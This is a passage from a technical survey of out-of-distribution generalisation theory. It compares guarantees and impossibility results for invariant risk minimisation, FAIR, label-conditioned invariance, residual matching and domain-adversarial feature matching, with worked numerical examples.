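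The theorem needs a broad set of environments, but a broad set makes condition 1 harder to meet. In Kamath and colleagues' example, IRM chooses the wrong one of two invariant features, both of which keep their relation to the label throughout a narrow set of environments. Toyota and Fukumizu's set would include environments that break the relation for X₂, so X₂ would no longer count as invariant. But the training environments would then have to reveal every relation that could break in the set. The theorem also assumes an exact solution, so it gives no guarantee for IRMv1.

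### What FAIR needs from the training environments

Gu and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for selecting variables from a list. They assume that, for some unknown set of variables S*, the average of the label Y given S* is the same function m* in every environment.

Their identification condition applies to every other set of variables S. If regressing Y on S and S* together in the pooled data gives a result other than m*, the average of Y given S must differ between at least two environments, at values of S that occur in both. Any variables that would bias the prediction must therefore have a relation to the label that observably changes between training environments. Gu and colleagues call this condition minimal because, when it fails, a second set of variables also looks invariant, and only data from more environments could show which set is right.

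Invariant causal prediction needs a stronger condition than FAIR does. Suppose X₁ and X₃ both cause Y, but the average of Y given X₁ alone is also stable across environments. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes its tests, so it would drop X₃. FAIR's condition allows this case because {X₁} is part of S* and so adds no bias to a regression on all of S*. FAIR keeps both causes because they predict Y better together.

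The penalty weight γ depends on two quantities:

- the bias b(S), which is the average squared difference between m* and the pooled regression on S and S* together;
- the heterogeneity d(S), which is the average squared difference between each environment's own regression on S and the pooled regression on S.

Including spurious variables can reduce the squared error by up to b(S), but the penalty for their instability is γ times d(S). Let γ* be the largest ratio b(S)/d(S) among sets S with nonzero bias. The theorem requires γ to be at least 8γ*.

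The ratio of bias to heterogeneity can be very large, as it is in Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example with linear predictors. The bias there is 14.06 for any set that contains X₂. For X₁ and X₂ together, the ratio is the 2,080 calculated earlier. For X₂ alone, the heterogeneity is only 0.0037 and the ratio is about 3,750. The theorem would therefore require a γ of about 30,000, far above the 36 that Gu and colleagues recommend. Their reassurance that weak spurious variables do little harm applies only when this ratio is not too large.

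For a neural network ĝ of depth L and width N, trained on n examples from each environment, the error bound has the form:

‖ĝ − m*‖ ≤ C × [approximation error + NL(log n)^(3/2)/√n + γδ, if δ > s].

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−100), where C is a constant that does not depend on n. The approximation error is the distance between m* and the best network of that size that uses only S*. The next term comes from limited data. In the last term, δ is the error in estimating the hardest regression among all subsets of variables and all environments, and s is a threshold. While δ exceeds s, FAIR may still include variables that bias the prediction. Once δ is below s, this term disappears and FAIR keeps all of S* and excludes those variables. A large γ weakens the guarantee because it multiplies the last term and lowers s.

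With enough data, the error falls as fast as if the analyst had known S*. With a suitable network size and ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate is n^(−α/(2α+1)), where α is the smoothness of the hardest part of m* divided by the number of variables in that part. If that part combines three variables and has bounded second derivatives, α is 2/3 and the error shrinks as n^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times as much data. The spurious relations can be much more complicated than m* without slowing this rate.

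### Which variables FAIR finds, and why two environments can suffice

S* can include variables that do not cause Y. Gu and colleagues analyse causal models with no hidden common causes, in which the environments intervene on the inputs but not on the mechanism that generates Y. S* then contains the direct causes of Y, any effects of Y that the interventions have not reached, and the other direct causes of those effects. They call these variables the "pragmatic direct causes". In the beer example, only the frequency of X₁ differs between environments, so S* contains both X₁ and X₂.

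Recovering only the direct causes of Y generally requires the environments to include interventions on every effect of Y that does not descend from another effect. In one of Gu and colleagues' graphs, Y has effects X₆, X₇ and X₈, and X₈ also descends from X₇. Interventions on X₆ and X₇ are enough, because the change in X₇ also affects X₈.

Two environments can be enough because the second can contain all the necessary interventions. The identification condition requires only a difference between some pair of environments, and FAIR compares the whole conditional average, so one comparison can expose many spurious variables. Gu and colleagues say that IRM needs at least as many environments as variables, even for linear models, so 70 variables would require at least 70 environments.

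The guarantee for new environments is narrower than Chang and colleagues'. If a new environment intervenes only on inputs that the training environments already varied, the average of Y given S* stays the same. Under further technical conditions, no other set with this property predicts better. For the beer reviews, this guarantee favours the pair, which keeps its lower loss when only the frequency of X₁ changes. Chang and colleagues' theorem favours X₁ for the same data because their opponent may also change X₂.

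### Features that look the same within each class

Unlike predictive invariance, label-conditioned invariance gives a direct bound on risk. If the features of cows have the same distribution in every environment, and so do the features of camels, then a classifier based on those features has the same error rate on each animal in every environment. If those error rates are 4% and 12%, its overall error in a new environment must be between 4% and 12%, whatever the proportion of cows.

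*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some useful features, the conditionally invariant components, have the same distribution given the label across several labelled training environments and an unlabelled target environment. The remaining features may change between environments.

A classifier can do better still if it adjusts to the new label frequencies, which we can estimate using these features. Suppose the training data are half cows and half camels, and a classifier based on invariant features is right for 90% of each. In the target environment, it labels 74% of the pictures as cows. If q is the true share of cows, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.74, so q is 0.8. Wu and colleagues would then retrain the classifier with a weight of 1.6 on cows and 0.4 on camels, while keeping the penalty for label-conditioned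 invariance.

For any classifier w ∘ Φ, they prove that:

target risk ≤ weighted training risk + error in the weights + Ψ.

Each of the first two terms takes the largest error for any class in each training environment and averages it over those environments. Ψ measures how far Φ is from label-conditioned invariance. Within one class, an allowed classifier may give a particular answer more or less often in the target than in a training environment. Ψ is the largest such difference over all classes, allowed classifiers and training environments. The proof follows almost directly from this definition, because the error rate within each class can change by at most Ψ between a training environment and the target.

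In the beer example, a classifier that copies X₂ has a 10% error rate in training. If X₂ later agrees with Y only 10% of the time, Ψ is 0.8. With exact weights, the bound is 10% + 80% = 90%, which is also the classifier's actual error rate. The bound is correct here, but it could not have been used to predict the failure, because measuring Ψ requires labels from the target environment. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers can check invariance across the training environments but must assume that it extends to the target.

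The assumption is easier to judge in a more specific model. Suppose the label causes the inputs, the noise is Gaussian, and each environment shifts the class averages within a limited set of directions. For linear features, the differences in class averages between training environments then bound Ψ up to a factor that measures how far the target's shifts exceed those in training. If the shifts are random, the number of training environments must grow at least in proportion to the number of directions to keep this factor from becoming large.

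In a simple two-class version of this model, discarding the disturbed inputs does little harm if enough others remain, because the gap between the best conditionally invariant classifier and the best classifier for the target shrinks exponentially with the number of undisturbed inputs. The gap can be large when many inputs are disturbed.

Wu and colleagues also use invariant features to detect when another classifier has failed. Suppose there is no label shift, and a marginal adversary produces a classifier that is right on every picture from country A and wrong on every picture from country B. A second classifier, based on invariant features, has an error rate of 5% in both countries. The two classifiers therefore disagree on 5% of pictures in A and 95% in B, a rise of 90 percentage points. According to the theorem, the change in the first classifier's risk differs from this change in disagreement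 by at most twice the second classifier's training error, which is 10 points. The first classifier made no errors in A, so it must be wrong on at least 80% of B's pictures, and reaching this conclusion requires no labels from B.

### Matching residuals under label shift

A conditionally invariant classifier may discard features that would help in the target environment. Chen and Bühlmann try to recover some of that information with residual matching (CIRM), which first removes the part of the inputs that the invariant features explain and then matches one training environment with the target.

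They first show why label shift makes an assumption of this kind necessary. Suppose Y has mean a_Y, and X equals 2Y plus mean-zero noise plus a shift a_X. If X has mean 3 in the target environment, the mean of Y could be 1.5 with a_X = 0, 1 with a_X = 1, or 0 with a_X = 3. The unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in all three cases, but the best predictions differ.

Their theorem covers linear models in which the label causes the inputs, and environments shift only the averages of the label and the inputs. It has two further assumptions. The shifts in the inputs must leave at least one direction undisturbed, and the target's shift must be a combination of the differences between training environments. Let σ² be the variance of the label, Δ the difference in average label between the chosen training environment and the target, and K one plus the strength of the label's signal in the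 directions that the method can still use. The target risk is then:

- for marginal matching, σ²/K + Δ²;
- for residual matching, σ²/K + Δ²/K².

K can differ between the two formulas because label shift changes the direction that marginal matching discards. Marginal matching forces the average prediction to stay the same in both environments, so it misses the whole change in the average label. Residual matching lets the prediction follow that change and misses only 1/K of it.

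To compare the formulas numerically, suppose σ² is 1 and ten inputs share a total signal of 9 equally. The training environments disturb six of the inputs but have the same average label, and the target differs from the chosen training environment in one of those six.

| Method | Target risk, Δ = 0 | Target risk, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear predictor for the target | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Residual matching | 0.110 | 0.158 |
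| Conditionally invariant features only | 0.217 | 0.406 |
| Marginal matching | 0.110 | more than 4 |

Residual matching does better than using only the invariant features because it discards one input instead of six. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable under these assumptions because the training shifts may include the direction in which the label moves the inputs. The theorem also fails when some inputs cause the label and others result from it. Chen and Bühlmann give an example of this kind in which all three matching methods can do worse than the causal predictor.

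### Matching the condition to the causal structure

Wang and Veitch assume that hidden factors such as lighting affect the input but do not cause the label. They also assume that a hidden common cause links these factors to the label, and that environments differ only in how that common cause is distributed. Their ideal representation would stay the same if someone changed only the lighting, a property they call counterfactual invariance.

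They prove that this kind of shift is compatible with exactly three families of causal structure. For the part of the input that the hidden factors do not affect, each family keeps a different distribution stable:

- In anticausal problems, such as diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina, the distribution of the features given the label is stable, which is label-conditioned invariance.
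- In "confounded descendant" problems, the probability of the label given the features is stable, which is predictive invariance. An example is predicting disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects, when patient demographics distort the results differently in each hospital.
- In "confounded outcome" problems, such as judging whether a review is helpful, the distribution of the features is stable, which is marginal invariance.

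The proof follows the arrows in each causal diagram to find which distributions the common cause can affect. It shows only that the ideal representation satisfies the condition for its family. Other representations, such as a constant, may satisfy it too. Wang and Veitch also find that how invariance relates to performance in new environments depends on the causal structure, and that for some structures invariance offers no guarantee.

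Three small examples from Chen and Bühlmann show how much a mismatch can raise the target risk. Each compares ordinary regression on one training environment with a version that also makes the average prediction the same in the training and target environments, a simple form of marginal invariance. When the inputs cause the label, matching raises the target risk from 0.200 to 16.333. When the label causes the inputs and the label's distribution is stable, matching lowers the risk from 2.600 to 0.086. The third example has two inputs and adds label shift, and there matching raises the risk from 0.200 to 4.066.

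Wang and Veitch identify one approach that works for all three families. If a developer can produce versions of each input with every possible value of the hidden factors, and forces the representation to be the same for all versions, training finds the best counterfactually invariant predictor. For the cows, this would mean placing each animal on every possible background. In practice, developers rarely know all the factors, and a careless transformation can change the label. For example, recolouring a bird can turn it into another species.

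### The assumptions compared

In the table, "training data" means labelled data from the training environments, without labels from the target.

| Theorem | Invariance assumed | Environments needed | Shifts covered | Can training data confirm the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Predictive, for the causal feature | One for training, one for testing | Any change that preserves the label's probability given its cause | No |
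| Toyota and Fukumizu | Predictive, with the same invariant representations in training as everywhere else | Unknown in general | Any change that preserves the label's distribution given X₁ | No |
| Gu and colleagues (FAIR) | Equal average label given S* | Two can suffice | Interventions on inputs that already varied in training | Partly: data can reveal competing invariant sets, but not future interventions |
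| Wu and colleagues | Label-conditioned, for some useful features | Several with labels, plus unlabelled target inputs | Label shift, and changes in the other features | Only across the training environments |
| Chen and Bühlmann (residual matching) | Label-conditioned, in a linear anticausal model | At least two with labels, plus unlabelled target inputs | Shifts in the average label, and in average inputs along directions seen in training | Only across the training environments |
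| Wang and Veitch | Depends on the causal family | No number given | Changes in a hidden common cause of the label and the spurious factors | No: the causal family has to come from knowledge of the problem |

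## Theorems that rule generalisation out

A guarantee doesn't cover data that violate its assumptions. Several theorems describe some of these cases, in which a representation passes, or very nearly passes, a test for invariance but the predictor built on it fails in a new environment. The causes include too few training environments, label shift and a lack of labels in the target environment.

### A Gaussian model with hidden features

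Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study IRM with unlimited data from every training environment. Their model generates each example in three steps:

1. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
2. The invariant features z_c have a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same everywhere. The environmental features z_e have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which can differ between environments.
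3. A function f combines the features into the observed input, x = f(z_c, z_e).

The function f loses no information about the features, but it may be as complicated as the process that turns an animal and a landscape into pixels. The right predictor uses only z_c. Label frequencies never change in this model, so z_c satisfies predictive, label-conditioned and marginal invariance at once, and failures here cannot come from a conflict between the three conditions.

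### Too few environments

Suppose f is linear and the representation must be linear too. Let d_e be the number of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the right predictor is IRM's best solution if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some representation that includes environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint exactly and has a lower training risk than the right predictor.

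For example, suppose two background features, greenness and cloudiness, average 1.5 and 0.5 for cows in country A, and 0.5 and 1.5 for cows in country B. Shape averages 1 for cows in both countries. The averages for camels are the negatives of those for cows, every feature has variance 1, and the two animals are equally common.

Each background feature is unstable by itself. The log-odds of "cow" rise by 3 for each unit of greenness in A but by only 1 in B, and these rates are reversed for cloudiness. But the sum of greenness and cloudiness has mean 2 and variance 2 for cows in both countries, so the log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of the sum in both. A representation made of shape and this sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint.

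| Features used | Error in both training countries | Error if the background averages change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of greenness and cloudiness | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Shape and the sum | 4.2% | 71.8% |

With equal amounts of data from each country, ERM gives the predictor in the last row. No penalty weight can make IRM select a predictor that uses shape alone, because the ERM predictor's penalty is zero. The failures that Kamath and colleagues found came from IRMv1's weak test, whereas this one occurs under IRM's exact constraint.

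A third country solves the problem unless its two background averages also add up to 2. If they are 1 and 0.3, the log-odds in that country rise by only 1.3 for each unit increase in the sum of the two features, and no other weighting of the features is stable across all three countries. In general, each environment after the first removes one direction that a linear representation could use. With 100 environmental features and 30 environments, 71 directions remain.

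The predictor in the table that uses only the background also does better in training than the correct one. In simulations with all variances equal to 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this can happen until the number of environments approaches the number of environmental features (d_e) minus the number of invariant features. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 environments.

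They also trained IRM on data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations with the label held. With fewer than seven environments, IRM generally matched ERM and failed when those correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the right predictor, as the theorem predicts. The earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues would have required nine. But training was unstable and often ended at ERM's solution unless the experimenters carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

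For photographs, nobody knows how many environmental features there are, so a developer cannot check whether the number of environments is above the threshold.

### Why FAIR can need only two environments

FAIR's guarantee can hold with two environments however many spurious variables there are. This is consistent with the threshold because FAIR only chooses among recorded variables. In the same example, it can include or exclude greenness and cloudiness but cannot replace them with their sum. Any set that contains either one gives a different probability of "cow" in the two countries, so shape alone is the only useful set that gives the same probability in both.

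A predictor could still add the two variables after selecting both. FAIR's adversary would then receive greenness and cloudiness separately, and it could exploit the fact that greenness matters more in A. IRM tests only the representation, which contains only the sum. Gu and colleagues attribute FAIR's advantage to its exact test of invariance and to this focus on the variables in use. In this example, the focus explains the advantage, because IRM's exact test also fails.

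The number of candidates also matters. A list of d variables has 2^d subsets but infinitely many weighted sums. When d_e is large, most of these sums remain candidates even after a second environment is added.

FAIR's advantage depends on shape being recorded as a separate variable, which the pixels of a photograph do not provide. The theorem from Rosenfeld and colleagues covers hidden features mixed by an unknown function, so the two theorems describe different problems and do not conflict.

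### Non-linear representations

Adding environments does not give the same protection when the representation can be non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost identical to the right one in training but behaves like the ERM predictor in most other environments.

The construction relies on a property of Gaussian data with many dimensions. If the variance is 1, an example's squared distance from its mean is close to d_e, with little variation in relative terms. A ball of radius √(2d_e) around each training mean therefore contains nearly all the examples from that environment. The construction places a ball around μ_e and another around −μ_e for every training environment, to cover both labels. The representation is then:

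- Φ(x) = (z_c, 0) if z_e lies inside any of the balls;
- Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e) if z_e lies outside all of them.

The final predictor uses ERM's weights on both kinds of feature. Inside the balls, it receives zeros in place of the environmental features, so its predictions match those of the right predictor. Outside the balls, it makes the same predictions as ERM.

Inside the balls, the environmental features are zero, so changing the final predictor's weights on them doesn't affect the loss. Only examples outside the balls contribute to the slope that IRM penalises. If a training example falls outside with probability p, the slope is at most p times the average size of the features there, so the penalty, which is the slope squared, is at most of order p². The theorem shows that for balls of this size p is at most e^(−d_e/8), where d_e is the number of environmental features. With 100 such features,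 that is about four examples in a million.

A larger penalty weight λ is not a practical remedy. Using the environmental features outside the balls lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to p, so the penalty outweighs this gain only if λ is at least of order 1/p. Ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, λ would have to be at least about 270,000 for 100 environmental features and 70 billion for 200.

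For example, suppose five training environments have means of length 10 at right angles to one another, and the test environment's mean is minus their sum. Test examples then have an average squared distance of at least 500 from the centre of every ball, while the balls have a squared radius of only 200. Nearly every test example therefore gets ERM's prediction, and the reversed background makes nearly all of these predictions wrong. If shape has an average of ±1 and variance 1, the right predictor would still be correct 84% of the time.

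The general theorem gives an error above 97.5%, minus a small term for test examples that fall inside the balls. It requires the reversed features to be strong enough to outweigh the invariant ones, and ERM's predictor to work reasonably well in each training environment. The new mean must also be far from every training mean μ_e and its mirror image −μ_e. Exactly reversing a single training environment would not cause this failure, because the balls around −μ_e cover that case.

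The same predictor also makes related methods fail. Only the fraction p of examples outside the balls can make its error rate differ from the right predictor's, so a penalty on the variance of error rates across environments is at most p²/4.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a bad predictor can have a nearly perfect objective value, but so does the right predictor, and the theorem does not determine which of them training would find. The bad predictor needs a representation that detects whether a background is familiar and changes its output accordingly, which ordinary training may or may not produce. The theorem therefore shows that a low value of the penalised objective is not enough for a guarantee when Φ is unrestricted. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. Toyota and Fukumizu's positive theorem avoids the problem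 by assuming an exact solution and that invariance in training carries over to all other environments.

### The cost of marginal invariance under label shift

Label shift causes a different failure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* derives a lower bound on the combined error in a labelled environment A and an unlabelled environment B. The bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. With base-2 logarithms, d lies between 0 and 1.

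Let Ŷ be the predicted label and ε the error rate. The proof combines three facts:

1. The prediction is a function of Φ, and processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so d(Ŷ_A, Ŷ_B) ≤ d(Φ_A, Φ_B).
2. The triangle inequality gives d(Y_A, Y_B) ≤ d(Y_A, Ŷ_A) + d(Ŷ_A, Ŷ_B) + d(Ŷ_B, Y_B).
3. A classifier that makes few errors predicts each label about as often as it occurs: d(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε in each environment.

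Together they give √ε_A + √ε_B ≥ d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Φ_A, Φ_B). If the right-hand side is not negative, squaring both sides leads to the theorem:

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ [d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Φ_A, Φ_B)]².

This lower bound rises as the features match more closely. Neither more data nor a separate representation function for each environment can remove it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, whose discriminator also receives the predicted labels.

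The bound can be far below the true minimum. Suppose cows make up 75% of the pictures in A and 25% in B. With exact marginal invariance, the theorem gives a lower bound of 9.4% on the combined error. But a classifier on such features labels the same share q of pictures as cows in both countries, so its error is at least |q − 0.75| in A and |q − 0.25| in B. The combined error is therefore at least 50%.

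The same argument works for approximate invariance. The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. For two classes, the combined error is at least the difference in label frequency minus TV(Φ_A, Φ_B).

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* also reports experiments with Ganin and colleagues' network on three digit datasets with different label frequencies. In four transfers between them, accuracy on the target dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled training data kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, although other effects of long training could contribute.

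### Label flipping

Matching the features can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. In another example from *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, inputs in environment A are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Inputs in environment B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is correct on every input in both environments.

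Now let Φ add 1 to the inputs from A and subtract 1 from those from B. The transformed inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both environments, so marginal invariance holds exactly. But the label is 1 for values above ½ in A and for values below ½ in B. Any classifier is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The lower bound for label shift is zero here, because each label occurs half the time in both environments.

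The upper bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which motivated marginal matching, still holds in this example but is no longer useful. One of its terms is the lowest combined error any single classifier can reach, and Φ raises it from 0 to 1 by losing information. For example, Φ maps both −0.25 and 1.75 to 0.75, although their labels differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses this kind of loss and notes that the resulting error is unobservable. Its own bound measures how far the two environments fail to overlap.

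A different representation would work perfectly. If Φ maps each input x from B to 2 − x, the label is 1 when the feature is above ½ in both environments. The feature distributions again match exactly, and the error in A can again be zero. Marginal matching therefore cannot distinguish the good representation from the bad one without labels from B.

Wu and colleagues define a label-flipping feature as one whose correlation with some class has opposite signs in the training and target environments. If such a feature predicts the label well in training and has the same overall distribution in both environments, marginal matching can select it.

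### A bound on domain confusion

In *DisRFM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers for graphs, such as the structures of molecules. They prove that removing information about the environment from a representation can also remove information about the label. In their toy model, a structural property determines the label Y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The environment E, also 0 or 1, agrees with Y with probability 1 − η, where η < ½. The representation depends only on the structural property.

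Each environment is then a mixture of the two classes:

- P(Φ | E = 0) = (1 − η) P(Φ | Y = 0) + η P(Φ | Y = 1)
- P(Φ | E = 1) = η P(Φ | Y = 0) + (1 − η) P(Φ | Y = 1)

Subtracting one line from the other gives a difference between environments equal to (1 − 2η) times the difference between classes. If adversarial training reduces the total variation between environments to at most δ, the total variation between classes is at most δ/(1 − 2η). The best possible accuracy for two equally common classes is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation between classes, so it is at most ½[1 + δ/(1 − 2η)].

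With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the total variation between classes is at most 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, so the best balanced accuracy is about 53%. Without the adversary, the same property would give 100%. At η = 0.45, where the environment is almost unrelated to the label, the limit rises to 75%.

These numbers depend on Φ containing no other information about the environment. If it does, it can misrepresent some examples so that the environments look alike, as in the earlier case of cows represented as camels. The total variation argument for label shift then gives the limit. At η = 0.1 the label frequencies differ by 80 percentage points, so the two error rates must add up to at least 75 points, and the best average accuracy is 62.5%.

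### Which failures conditioning on the label avoids

Label-conditioned invariance avoids some of these failures but not all. The table assumes that the method has true labels from every environment it compares.

| Failure | Does label conditioning avoid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift under marginal invariance | Yes | A perfect classifier satisfies the condition at any label frequencies |
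| Label flipping | Yes | The features of each class differ between environments |
| The domain-confusion bound | Yes | Within each class, Φ is already independent of the environment |
| Too few environments, linear case | Only if the variances differ | With equal variances, a sum can have the same distribution within each class |
| Non-linear representation with balls | No | Within each class, the environments differ only on the fraction p of examples |

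*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proves that, under label-conditioned invariance, the errors in two environments sum to at most twice the highest class error rate, because each class has the same error rate in both environments. With the earlier error rates of 4% for cows and 12% for camels, and with 75% cows in A and 25% in B, the sum is 16%. Marginal invariance would make the sum at least 50%.

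The linear example still fails because, among cows, the sum of greenness and cloudiness has the same Gaussian distribution in both countries, so a discriminator for cows cannot distinguish them. If the variance of the background features differed between A and B, every weighted sum of them would have a different spread in each country. Two environments would then be enough for an adversary that compares whole distributions, but IRM could still find a stable combination because it only requires the best final predictor to match.

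Under either condition, even a perfect discriminator could barely detect the non-linear predictor. With 100 environmental features, the discriminator could gain an advantage on only about four training examples in a million.

Much of the advantage disappears when the target has no labels. A method can estimate the target's label frequencies, reweight the training data to match them, and then match the overall feature distributions. This avoids the lower bound for label shift but does not prevent label flipping. In the interval example, the label frequencies are already equal, so reweighting changes nothing and the flipped representation still matches.

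*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* gives a condition under which matching the reweighted features implies label-conditioned invariance. Each class must occupy its own region of the feature space, and this region must be the same in both environments. The flipped representation violates the condition, but detecting the violation requires the target labels. Wang and colleagues also recommend matching within classes, using predicted labels. Their bound on target risk includes a term for errors in those labels and another for the difference in label frequencies. In their toy model with η = 0.1, the second term is 0.8, so the bound gives little information even about a perfect classifier.

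### What more information can restore

In the linear case, a list of recorded variables that includes the stable ones, or more than d_e suitable environments, can be enough for generalisation. For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is possible if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments, but ERM could then be expected to do as well. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar condition. A predictor that is optimal in every training environment generalises if those environments together contain every combination of causal and spurious factors. With ten yes-or-no background features, meeting this condition requires each of their 1,024 combinations to occur with every possible value of the causal factors.

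Their theorem also relies on a causal structure in which the spurious factors add nothing to the prediction once the causal factors are known, so one predictor can be optimal in every environment. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the label generates the environmental features, so they improve prediction even when z_c is known. The best predictor for each environment therefore uses them, and coverage alone does not change that.

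Vuong and colleagues give two alternatives to full coverage, either a representation already known to be invariant or a complete set of transformations that change the input without changing the invariant information. With few training environments, the data are not enough to confirm that any of these sufficient conditions holds. Vuong and colleagues also prove that a representation must retain all the information about the invariant part of the input, and argue that methods that align features can violate this requirement. The domain-confusion bound is an extreme case, in which the representation must discard nearly all the useful information.

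Label flipping is easier to correct. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate in the target and its flipped version has 95%. If we label three random target pictures and keep the classifier that gets more of them right, we pick the better one more than 99% of the time. A few labels help much less when the candidates have similar error rates.

Features that are truly conditionally invariant can help when the target has no labels. Wu and colleagues propose JointDIP, which matches the joint distribution of the new features and the invariant ones between a training environment and the target. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and an invariant shape detector is right 90% of the time. A second feature is high for all cows and no camels in training, and the reverse in the target. The feature is high half the time in both, so marginal matching detects no change. But "high" and a detector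 output of "cow" occur together in 45% of training pictures and only 5% of target pictures. Joint matching penalises this difference, provided the detector's invariance extends to the target.

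## Limits set by samples, computation and training

Most of the theorems so far assume unlimited data and an exact solution to the training problem. With limited data, even an invariant feature seems to vary between environments. In the beer example, the overall verdict has a true predictive penalty of 0.0012 nats, but in a sample of 1,000 reviews, an invariant yes-or-no feature would have an estimated penalty of about 0.001 nats on average by chance alone. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would need about 4,100 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting the verdict's instability.

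### How much data IRM needs

An early comparison with ERM came from Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They consider a finite set of H candidate predictors and let IRM accept any predictor with a gradient penalty of at most ε. Up to constants, and with probability at least 1 − δ:

- ERM needs log(H/δ)/ν² examples to come within ν of the lowest possible training risk;
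- IRM needs log(H/δ)/ε² examples to come within a distance of order √ε of the ideal invariant predictor.

The result for IRM covers linear and polynomial models in which some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. In these models, IRM needs 16 times as much data to halve its distance to the ideal predictor, while ERM stays biased no matter how much data it gets. If the relation between the label and the full input never changes, both methods approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data.

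IRM's guarantee also requires many environments. Ahuja and colleagues' result requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, or about 100 for ten inputs and a quadratic model.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that the number of examples needed per environment falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof assumes that the average training loss of one classifier shared by all environments is no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each, when in fact it is no lower. If two environments give every picture opposite labels, separate classifiers can be perfect while any shared one has an average error of 50%. Zheng's bound on the excess loss would still shrink to zero with more data, so the proposed law fails when environments conflict.

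### Environments chosen by an adversary

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) assume no relation between the training environments and the target. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool built from large hospitals' data and used in rural areas. An adversary may choose every environment, as long as some classifier in a given class has an error of at most α in each training environment.

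No method can guarantee a low error in the target under these conditions, so the guarantee is relative. It compares the learner with the classifiers in the class whose error is at most β in every training environment, where β is larger than α. The learner's target error can be at most ε higher than the highest target error among these classifiers. If cows appear on grass in every training country, the rule "green means cow" may be one of these classifiers, and the guarantee then allows the learner to fail on beaches.

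Let k be the number of training environments and d the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is:

[β/(β − α)²] × k × (d + log(1/δ)).

The number of samples needed to learn one predictor that does well on k known distributions grows only with the sum k + d. The product kd appears here because, in the hardest cases, only one classifier remains and the learner has to identify it completely.

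The sample requirement falls if the learner may also compete with classifiers that fail in a fraction γ of the training environments, because the factor k then becomes 1/γ. Suppose α is 5%, β is 10%, d is 100 and there are 1,000 hospitals. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the δ term, the strict version needs about 4 million examples, and the version with γ = 1% needs about 400,000. The learner needs fewer examples because it samples only some of the hospitals. With only 100 hospitals, γ = 1% would not reduce the requirement, because 1/γ would equal k. The relaxed guarantee is also weaker, since adding classifiers to the set can make the worst one worse.

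Dwork and colleagues also study environments drawn at random from a larger population, which allows a stronger guarantee. The total number of labelled examples can then be independent of k, but k must still grow with a measure of how differently the class can behave across environments.

### A few labels from the target

Labelled examples from the target do not reduce these worst-case requirements until there are about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² of them, which is enough to train on the target alone. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is around 40,000 examples.

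Causal knowledge can make a small target sample much more useful. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with plentiful training data and n labelled target examples. The learner starts with a short list of feature sets that may be invariant. For skin cancer, one set might contain only the causes of the disease, and another might add a symptom that may behave differently in the new population. The learner fits one predictor per set on the training data and uses the target labels to choose among the predictors.

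Success depends on the margin, the difference in target risk between the best candidate and the others. With M candidates, a margin above roughly log(M)/n is enough, provided the training data are sufficient and the input distribution does not shift too much. The number of target labels then needs to grow only with the number of features d, while learning without causal knowledge needs on the order of d/ε labels to reach an excess risk of ε.

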